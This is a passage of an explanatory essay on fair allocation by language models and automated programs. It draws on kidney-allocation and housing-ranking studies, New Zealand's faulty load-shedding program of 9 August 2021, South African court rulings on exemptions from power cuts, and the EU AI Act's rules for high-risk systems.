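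Whether B could have known the risk also affected the models' ratings much more than people's. The models' average rating of B's responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.07 out of 7 when B knew to 2.08 when B had no easy way to find out. People's averages differed by only 0.41 across the versions. Here the models' pattern seems easier to defend, because blame normally requires that someone could have known better. It would also be more lenient towards patients from places with poor health information.

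Blame also affects who loses power. Pakistan's distributors cut power to areas where bills go unpaid, and PJM wanted to cut off new data centres first because it held them responsible for the shortage. A model that ignores a patient's smoking when allocating kidneys might also ignore a district's unpaid bills when allocating power, but kidney cases can't show whether it would.

### Why the two kidney studies differ

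Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the earlier one to differences between the patients in each study. In the older study, the patients differed in age, dependants or health, which a model could treat as legitimate reasons to prefer one of them. In the newer study, they differed only in past conduct, whose medical effects had been cancelled out. On this account, models choose readily when they find a relevant difference and randomise when patients differ only in blame.

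This is probably right, but it doesn't explain why the models picked the lighter drinker in some of the older pairs that also differed only in drinking. Those descriptions didn't specify that both patients would do equally well after a transplant, so the models may have treated drinking as a sign of worse prospects. The newer models may also behave differently, since only Llama 3.3 was tested in both studies. Running the 2026 models on the older pairs would help settle this.

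### Making an allocation and picking one

The form of a question can affect a model's allocation as much as the facts do. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 to divide goods fairly, 100 times for each problem. In one problem, three items and five units of money are to be divided among three people, who value the items as follows.

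| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the item with their own number, they have 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to person 2 then leaves everyone with 45. People proposed this in about 55% of their answers, compared with 8% for GPT-4o and 2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never did. Person 3 would still rather have item 1. Giving the money to person 3 instead removes that envy but makes the totals unequal, at 45, 40 and 50. People chose this in only 13% of their answers.

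The results changed when the researchers let the models pick from a list of four or five ready-made divisions. GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal division in over 60% of its answers to each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it in over 70% of its answers to every problem except the one above. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 still almost never chose it.

GPT-4o and Claude probably produced unequal divisions more because they calculated poorly than because they were indifferent to inequality. In their explanations, the models hand out items one at a time to whoever values each most, and sometimes compare numbers wrongly. Current models are far better at such calculations, so the gap may have narrowed. It would still be sensible for a utility to have an optimizer work out the plans and use a model, if at all, only to choose among them. Whoever writes the list of plans would then have a lot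 of influence, because the model couldn't choose to rotate the outage if rotation weren't on it.

### Efficiency or equality?

Other experiments seem to disagree about which way models lean. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models hand out tasks, standing in for jobs, to 12 smaller models of unequal ability. They scored each allocator by

(1 − Gini coefficient) × (tasks completed ÷ cost)

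so that neither equality nor efficiency alone would earn a high score. Most models concentrated the work on a few strong recipients, which Shi and colleagues describe as a utilitarian leaning. But a simple rule that favoured the recipients with the best record reached an efficiency of 122, and no model got above 70. The models had produced a lot of inequality without much efficiency to show for it, which looks at least partly like a lack of skill. Handing out tasks at random scored higher overall than 15 of the 20 models. Giving each task to whoever had received the fewest beat all of them.

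By contrast, *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on conflicts between four principles of medical ethics, and all 11 chose justice most often. They mostly took justice to mean equal distribution. The results may differ because the job experiment gave models running figures on returns, while the medical one asked them to choose between stated values.

Wording also affects how models judge their own share. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 150 people on dividing pirate treasure. When asked whether their share was acceptable, people said yes 73% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 30%. When asked whether they would keep it or swap with another pirate, people kept it 31% of the time and the model 26%. If a model that strict bargained for each district, it might reject a rota that the residents would accept.

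### Ranking households that need housing

Only one of these experiments used the records of real people waiting for help. In St. Louis, households seeking homeless services answer a questionnaire, and a points system ranks them with the most vulnerable first. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave the answers of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people to two language models. To protect privacy, they used small models that ran on their own machines. The models compared households two at a time, and the researchers turned these comparisons into a full ranking.

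They did this twice with each model and measured how well the rankings matched, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement between two runs of the same model ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. The models' agreement with the two official scoring systems ranged from −0.20 to 0.22.

The official scores are not a reliable standard either, so a model that differs from them is not necessarily wrong. For families and young people, the scores predicted who received intensive housing help only slightly better than chance, partly because that help depends on what housing is available. The models' instability is a more serious problem, because a family's place in the queue could depend on which run the office used.

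Eight other models, including GPT-4, judged only ten published pairs of households. When shown only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, all except GPT-3.5 tended to give the more intensive help to the household at lower risk, which is nearly the opposite of the city's policy. Pokharel and colleagues found that the models resembled members of the public in these tests, but an office that has decided to put the most vulnerable first needs a program that follows that decision. The tests do not show how today's larger models would rank the full set of records.

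### No test on blackouts

No one appears to have published an experiment asking language models which district should lose power. The closest studies use them for narrower tasks. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a model to copy an optimizer's decisions about which further lines to disconnect after a wildfire shut-off, so any fairness criterion it applies comes from the optimizer. In *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026), a model sets economic limits on electricity trading between households, with the aim of making energy costs less unequal. Ordinary software then checks every trade against the physics of the grid.

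The kidney results don't transfer easily to power outages, because districts can take turns losing power. A model that chooses at random between two patients might rotate an outage among districts, or it might pick one district at random and cut its power for four hours.

Researchers could use the invented town as a simple test. They could ask a model for a plan 100 times, each in a new conversation, and then ask it to choose from a list that includes rotation. They could give the losses in dollars in half the runs and in household-hours in the rest, and include the line about the 40 people on oxygen in only some runs. If the model cut power to the poor district, C, when losses were in dollars and to the business district, A, when they were in household-hours, whoever prepared the table would in effect have made the decision.

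### What a gap between models and people means

We can't tell whether a model's choice is right just by checking whether most people agree with it. Two-thirds of the people in the kidney study would have counted B's conduct, but many doctors and ethicists would not, and a hospital's rules might forbid it. Majorities can also be unfair to heavy drinkers or people with criminal records.

The human samples are also narrow. Participants in the kidney studies were mostly Western, and those in the treasure study lived mainly in the United States and Canada. Views on blame vary between cultures, so the gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

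Short invented cases, or vignettes, let researchers change one fact and see what difference it makes, which real records rarely allow. But they leave out blood types, travel times, appeals, the chance to ask another question, and the hospital's policy. A hospital that used a model would presumably give it written rules, so these experiments mainly show what a model does when the rules don't settle a case. Rules often don't settle close cases, which are also where models and people differ most.

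### The same model everywhere

A widely used model's odd preferences would affect patients at every hospital that uses it, whereas a hospital committee's affect only its own patients. Suppose three hospitals each consider the same patient, whom 17% of people would favour over the alternative. If a different person decides at each hospital, the chance that at least one chooses this patient is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. If all three use a model that chooses such patients 1% of the time, the chance is at most 3%.

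Likewise, if a hundred utilities used one model that slightly preferred to spare business districts from power cuts, homes could lose power first in a hundred towns, and no utility with the opposite preference would offset this. But researchers can test one model on thousands of cases before anyone uses it, which they could hardly do with a hundred committees, and a correction would reach every town at once.

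## What makes an automated allocation rule legitimate?

Suppose an engineer at the invented town's utility thinks the program is too hard on C, the poor district, and changes its weights without telling anyone. The new weights may well be better, but people in B, the rich suburb, who lose power because of them can still ask what gave the engineer the right to make the change. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund put this question to experts in general: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

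An allocation rule is legitimate when its makers have the right to decide for people who disagree, even if it isn't the best rule. If the town council had adopted the old weights after a public debate, someone in C could think them wrong and still have a reason to put up with them until the next vote. The council's right has limits, since no vote could entitle it to black out a district because of its residents' religion. But many rules fall within those limits, and someone has to be entitled to choose among them.

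### Elected bodies and experts

An elected body is the obvious candidate to set the rule, because residents who dislike the rule can vote its members out. A rule can also fail, whatever its merits, because the body that made it lacked the authority to do so. FERC, the US energy regulator, rejected PJM's plan to cut off new data centres before other customers, partly because the plan intruded on the states' authority.

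Elected bodies rarely settle the details, though. Texas, for instance, leaves each utility to choose between a gas compressor and a hospital when it can't supply both. A town council that told its utility to "balance cost and fairness" would have approved every value of β, the number that sets the weight of cost relative to equality, including the values that leave district C without power for all four hours. The council would have a better claim to have chosen the rule if it had first seen which districts would lose power under each value.

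Voting also does little to protect a permanent minority. B has 4,000 of the town's 17,000 households, so a council elected mostly by C and D could order the utility to cut power to B in every shortage.

Experts have a stronger claim to decide questions of fact. Engineers know how many megawatts of demand the grid must shed, and when the frequency is falling they may have only minutes to act. But they can't work out from that knowledge which district should lose power. Doctors can predict how long a patient will live, but Britain's liver transplant score counts survival over five years, and no medical finding shows that five years is the right period.

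### Accountability for reasonableness

American health insurers decide which treatments to pay for, although most are private companies that nobody elected. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked what could make an insurer's refusal to pay legitimate. They doubted that people would ever agree on principles precise enough to settle, for example, how much priority the sickest patients should get. They instead proposed four conditions that the decision process should meet, which they called "accountability for reasonableness". The table applies these conditions to Britain's load-shedding code.

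| Condition | What it requires | Britain's code |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone can read the decisions and the reasons for them | The government publishes the criteria for protected sites |
| Relevance | Fair-minded people would accept the reasons as relevant to meeting needs with limited resources | The reasons include danger to life and damage to plant |
| Appeal and revision | People can challenge a decision, and new evidence can change it | A site can go to the energy ministry, but a household has no such route |
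| Enforcement | Someone makes sure that the decision-maker meets the other three conditions | The ministry can overrule network operators |

The relevance condition is the hardest to apply. It rules out sparing B on the grounds that the mayor lives there, but it is less helpful in judging Pakistan's practice of cutting power to areas where bills go unpaid. Fair-minded people could accept both the distributors' reasons for the practice and the objections of paying households in those areas.

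Two utilities could also meet all four conditions yet choose different values of β. Daniels and Sabin can accept this because they asked who may choose among reasonable rules. A more practical worry is that appeals favour people with time and lawyers. In California, hospitals won a wider exemption, but people on life support at home did not.

### Choosing without knowing your place

Another idea is that a rule binds people if they would have agreed to it without knowing how it would affect them. Rawls called this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Laura Weidinger and colleagues tested it in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023), with 2,508 people in five studies. In one version, participants gathered wood in a game with three computer-controlled players, and some players had many more trees than others. Participants chose a rule for an AI assistant,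 which could either help whoever would add most to the group's total or help the worst off.

People who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst off more often than people who knew it. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice, and were more likely to stand by it after learning what their position was. Attitudes to risk and political views did not adequately explain the difference.

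In other experiments, people behind the veil favoured other rules. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman found that the veil made people more willing to take oxygen from one hospital patient to save nine others. Huang and other colleagues (2021) asked whether a younger or an older patient should get the last ventilator. Older participants mostly opposed favouring the younger patient, but behind the veil most of them supported it. In earlier experiments by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, most groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

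These results are compatible if people behind the veil mainly stop favouring themselves and then choose among the options the researcher offers. Weidinger's participants had only two rules to pick from, and taking turns was not one of them. A utility could still use the veil to check a rule by asking residents of B whether they would accept it if they might live in C.

The veil of ignorance is weaker as a source of authority. Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Someone in C can say that she never agreed to the rule. Telling her that she would have agreed behind the veil is an argument that the rule is fair, but it doesn't show who had the right to impose it.

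### Taking part

Real participation gives her a better answer if people take part. In 2024 Transpower, New Zealand's grid operator, invited comments on a change to how it shares out power cuts. It received one submission, from the electricity company Meridian, according to the Electricity Authority's *2025 Policy statement amendment* (2025). The Authority, which regulates the industry, considered the consultation adequate. That may be reasonable for a technical document, but households could hardly be said to have helped write the rule.

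Surveys that turn residents' answers into weights reach more people, but respondents can't object to the question. A utility could instead consult the people with the most at stake, such as the 40 oxygen users in D, the middle-income district. It could show them what each plan would mean for them and record what it changed in response. Their presence at a meeting adds little to the plan's authority if nothing they say could change the plan.

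### What changes when a program decides

Automation moves the decision to an earlier date. A control-room operator can respond to conditions during a shortage, whereas a program applies weights that someone chose months or years before. One advantage is that whoever sets the weights finds it harder to do a friend a favour, because they don't know when the shortage will come. But they can know which power lines supply which district, so they can still favour a district.

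Residents of C also have no time to appeal during an outage, because it lasts only an hour. They can challenge the rule beforehand or an error afterwards.

Some programs are also much harder to check than a rota. Few people could work out by hand why an optimizer choosing among hundreds of feeders picked theirs. If a utility never changes the default weights in software it buys, the software company has in effect set the utility's policy without anyone voting for it.

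The counter-argument is that human judgement is harder to inspect than an automated rule. An operator who cuts power by feel may send most of the outages to one district for years without noticing. The operator has no figure for how much an hour without power in district C counts against an hour in district B, so a council has nothing to check. If a program makes the cuts, the council can read its weights, change one and rerun last winter's shortages to see who would have lost power.

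This is a strong argument for publishing weights. It applies much better to optimizers than to language models, whose choices between plans may not follow any stated number. It also depends on someone examining the published weights. In New Zealand, a program with a written formula stayed in service for 14 years before anyone found out how badly it would work in a national emergency.

### New Zealand, 9 August 2021

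Transpower's Load Shed Restore program, which was not AI, calculated the most electricity each distributor could draw in a shortage, with the aim of sharing cuts equitably. Staff had used it about a dozen times in the previous year for local shortages, but never for a national one outside training, according to the Electricity Authority's *Immediate assurance review of the 9 August 2021 demand management event* (2021).

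That Monday night was one of the coldest of the year. Transpower warned at 1:02 p.m. that there might be too little generation for the evening, and declared an emergency at 5:10. The grid then lost 179 MW between 6:00 and 6:35 because weed blocked the intake of a hydroelectric station and the wind dropped. Demand reached a record 7,157 MW at 6:23. At 6:47 Transpower asked every distributor to reduce its load by 1%, or about 71 MW in all. National demand fell by that much within six minutes, and had fallen by 3% shortly before the program's figures went out at 7:09.

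The grid therefore no longer needed further cuts. The 7:09 notice was supposed to replace the flat 1% cut with a fairer share for each of 27 distributors and eight large users, but it required eight of them to cut more. Wellington Electricity was required to go from 551 MW to 430 MW, a cut of 22%, and Unison from 298 MW to 192 MW, a cut of 36%. Others received limits above their current use, and the limit for the country's aluminium smelter was nearly twice its usual consumption.

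Several distributors suspected a mistake and called Transpower. Its staff told Wellington Electricity and Unison to hold off, but they confirmed the wrong figures to Electra and to WEL Networks, which serves the Hamilton area, and those two companies disconnected more customers. Transpower did not send a general correction.

Just before 8:00, control-room staff tried to use the program again to plan the reconnection but ran into more problems. They abandoned it and at 8:20 told everyone to restore 5% of current load. All customers had power again by about 9:15. Four days later, Transpower suspended the program for national and island-wide shortages.

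More than 34,000 households lost power on 9 August 2021, some for over two hours. MBIE's *Investigation into electricity supply interruptions of 9 August 2021* (2021), the government inquiry, reports that power stations were meanwhile reducing their output because demand had fallen so much. One generating company called to complain that it was running about 120 MW below capacity.

### Which cuts did the program cause?

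In an agreed statement for the Electricity Rulings Panel's *Rulings Panel Decision C-2022-002* (2023), Transpower and the regulator described several faults in the program. It set each company's limit from its annual energy use, although the approved method for a shortage at peak times used each company's average peaks. A region that irrigates in summer can use a lot of energy over a year and fairly little on a winter evening. Staff also took industrial users off the list because they were distorting the results, but left their demand in the total, so the program spread their part of the cut over everyone else.

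The program's historical data also dated from 2017. An update earlier in 2021 had failed because of wrongly formatted dates, and nobody had checked it. After each software change, testers confirmed that the program still produced figures, but not that the figures were right. The instructions included a step called "sanity check results" but didn't explain what to look for, and staff skipped it that night.

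Even so, many households had lost power before the program's notice went out, because five distributors had already disconnected customers to meet the 1% request. One of them, WEL, can switch off water heaters by remote signal and leave the rest of the house on, as many New Zealand distributors can. It had turned off every heater it could in response to the early warnings and had none left by 6:00, so it met the 1% request by disconnecting 1,372 households. After the 7:09 notice, it disconnected another 16,379. When Transpower later corrected the errors and reran the program, WEL's limit was above its demand, so a working program would not have required the second group of cuts.

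MBIE blames the faulty notice for most of the disconnections across the country, but the agreed statement suggests that the notice caused closer to half. WEL and Electra cut off about 37 MW after the notice, while the inquiry puts all household disconnections at about 80 MW. The rest followed from the earlier request.

Those earlier cuts were unnecessary too. MBIE estimates that distributors left on 112 MW of water heaters and similar load, more than the 71 MW Transpower needed. Transpower could not see this reserve in real time and asked every distributor to cut the same percentage. WEL had acted early, and its customers lost power while other distributors still had water heaters running.

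Transpower (2021) said that a shortage of generation was the root cause of the power cuts and that its own errors had made them worse. The shortage explains why demand had to fall, but not why homes lost power before water heaters did.

### Equal treatment for whom?

The inquiry traced the problem to a rule that Transpower should try to ensure "equity between connected asset owners", which are companies, when it orders disconnections. MBIE called the rule ill-conceived and argued that equity between customers should come first, so that no household loses its heating or lights while another still has a water heater running. The rule gave standing to distributors, although the people who could be harmed were their customers.

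The regulator disagreed. The Electricity Authority's *9 August 2021 demand management event* (2022) argues that the rule covers only orders to disconnect, and that it never applied because Transpower had only requested reductions. This may be right in law, but it makes the events of that night look worse, because people lost power under a rule that, on the regulator's reading, did not apply. Distributors had treated the notice as a command, and MBIE found from recordings of calls that Transpower's staff had the equity rule in mind.

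The arrangement had looked legitimate by most of the tests above. Parliament had given Transpower its role, the regulator had approved a method, and experts ran the system. But it failed on both publicity and appeal. Distributors told the regulator that they had little idea what the notice was meant to achieve, so they could hardly tell whether a strange instruction was wrong.

In March 2025 the regulator dropped the formula based on past demand. Transpower now divides an ordered cut among companies in proportion to what each is drawing at the time. If three companies draw 50, 30 and 20 MW and must cut 10% in total, they cut 5, 3 and 2 MW, which a distributor can check in seconds. The new method alone would still disadvantage WEL for having acted early, but Transpower now asks for water heaters and other controllable load before it orders disconnections. The regulator has also changed the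 industry code so that Transpower can see more of that load, according to Scoop's *Transpower Working With Sector To Manage Winter Capacity Risks*.

### South Africa's courts and the exempt list

In early 2023, South Africa's state power company, Eskom, was almost always 4,000 to 6,000 MW short and cut power to different areas in turn, with some sites exempt. Nineteen applicants, including political parties, trade unions and two hospital doctors, challenged the list of exempt sites in the High Court in Pretoria. They asked for exemptions for public hospitals, clinics, schools and police stations, as well as water suppliers, phone networks and small shops selling perishable food.

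In *United Democratic Movement and Others v Eskom Holdings SOC Ltd and Others* (5 May 2023), the North Gauteng High Court found that the state had breached the rights to health care, education and security, since it had known for years that generating capacity would run out. The court ordered the Minister of Public Enterprises to take "all reasonable steps" within 60 days to keep public health facilities, public schools and police stations supplied with power, whether through exemptions, generators or any other source.

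That flexibility mattered because some hospitals are so embedded in the local network that sparing them would mean sparing a suburb or even a whole town. In the invented town, exempting a clinic in B, a school in C and a police station in D would leave only A, the business district, to cut, and cutting A alone would not cover a 20 MW shortage. Putting generators at the three sites instead would leave the rota unchanged. Daily Investor reports that Eskom's former chief executive, André de Ruyter, had warned that widespread exemptions could cause a national blackout.

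The government argued that the court was taking over its job, and the president said the applicants could have raised the matter in Parliament. The judges answered that the government was responsible for planning the country's power supply, but that the courts could order emergency relief for people whose rights it had breached. SAnews' *Public Enterprises to appeal load shedding judgement* (2023) reported that the minister announced an appeal within days, citing grid stability.

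The May order was temporary and lapsed when the applicants withdrew the rest of their case that September. On 1 December 2023, the North Gauteng High Court ruled in a parallel case brought by the Democratic Alliance. The court's summary begins, "If courts could end load shedding, they would but they cannot." The court made a very similar order against the new Minister of Electricity, with a deadline of 31 January 2024.

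The court refused the government and Eskom leave to appeal shortly before the 2024 election, so the December order still stood (Borotho, *Court refuses govt appeal on power cuts at hospitals, SAPS, schools*). According to The Citizen, the judges explained that the minister could not use the order to make Eskom do anything unlawful, which presumably includes breaking the rules that protect the grid. By then the country had gone about 50 days without load shedding, so there was little chance to see whether the minister would comply.

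Courts can protect a minority that keeps losing votes, and they have to give reasons, but they are less suited to redrawing a schedule of power cuts. The May judgment compares the cost of backup supplies with the losses from load shedding, but it doesn't estimate how much longer everyone else would be without power if the minister chose to exempt some users. Ordering an outcome and leaving the method to the minister was probably the most the judges could do well.

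### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) treats an AI system as high-risk when it is a safety component in the electricity supply, triages emergency patients or decides which emergency calls get help first. The supplier must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, make it keep logs and design it so that people can oversee and override it. The utility or hospital using the system must assign trained people to oversee it and keep the logs for at least six months.

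These duties would not apply to many allocators. The Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Transpower's program and an ordinary rota would therefore probably not count as AI. It is debatable whether a learned model that only chooses whose turn it is would be a "safety component", though one that sheds load to stop a collapse probably would be.

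The Act also gives patients more protection than electricity customers. Before using a triage system, a public hospital has to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. A patient seriously harmed by the system's output can ask the hospital to explain the AI's role. Both provisions exempt critical infrastructure, so a household in C whose power was cut off by an AI system would have no right to an explanation under the Act. Suppliers also register AI systems for electricity with national authorities instead of in the EU's public database, presumably for security reasons.

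The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for the uses described here, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The duties are too new for anyone to know how well they work.

### Before the shortage

The town has no time to argue during a blackout, so most of the debate has to happen beforehand. The council could vote on the weights, the odds in any draw and the list of exempt feeders after seeing the outages they would cause. Exemptions could expire every two years unless someone renews them, and a household missing from the medical register could appeal before an outage rather than during one.

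The utility should also test the program on past shortages and on deliberately bad data, and ask someone outside the company to check the results. On 9 August, Transpower had several hours' warning but did not use the time to test its program.

### During the shortage

Someone in the control room needs the power to overrule the program. But if that person can do so for any reason, the weights that the council approved no longer have much effect on who loses power. The town could limit overrides to cases of danger to life or obvious error, and require the operator to record the reason. Under that rule, an operator who learned that the oxygen users' batteries in D had run flat could switch off B instead of D, but could not spare B as a favour to a councillor.

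Telling people to watch for errors is not enough to ensure that they recognise one. The utility could program the system to hold any plan that would cut one area's power by more than, say, three times the average percentage until a person approves it. In New Zealand the target was 1%, so cuts of 22% and 36% would have triggered that check. Under-frequency relays would have to be exempt because they act in about half a second.

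### Afterwards

Within a few days, the utility could publish which feeders it switched off and for how long, the weights and data the program used, and every override. It would have to leave out medical details and anything that would help an attacker. An auditor could then rerun the program with correct data and compare the outages people had with those they should have had.

Someone other than the utility should do the audit. MBIE thought New Zealand's regulator had relied too much on Transpower's assessments of its own performance, and found that Transpower had not always acted on earlier reviews.

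In 2023 the Electricity Rulings Panel fined Transpower NZ$150,000 for breaches in 2021, when the maximum was NZ$200,000. The lost supply was worth at least NZ$496,000. The fine went to the government. The only parties to the case were the regulator, Transpower and energy companies, with no households, and none of them asked for compensation. Parliament raised the general maximum to NZ$2 million in 2022, too late to apply to these breaches, but a larger fine would not by itself have compensated anyone who lost power.

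Customers who lose power only when it is their fair turn in a rota arguably need no payment, because their neighbours take turns too. Those who lose power through a mistake have a much better claim. If a fault in the town's program left district C off for an extra hour, each household there would have paid 2.50 dollars to avoid it. Electricity North West found a ratio between what people would accept for an outage and what they would pay to avoid one. At that ratio, each household would be due about 22 dollars, or 175,000 dollars for the district. The regulator would have to stop the utility from adding this to everyone's bills, or the residents of C would be paying part of their own compensation.
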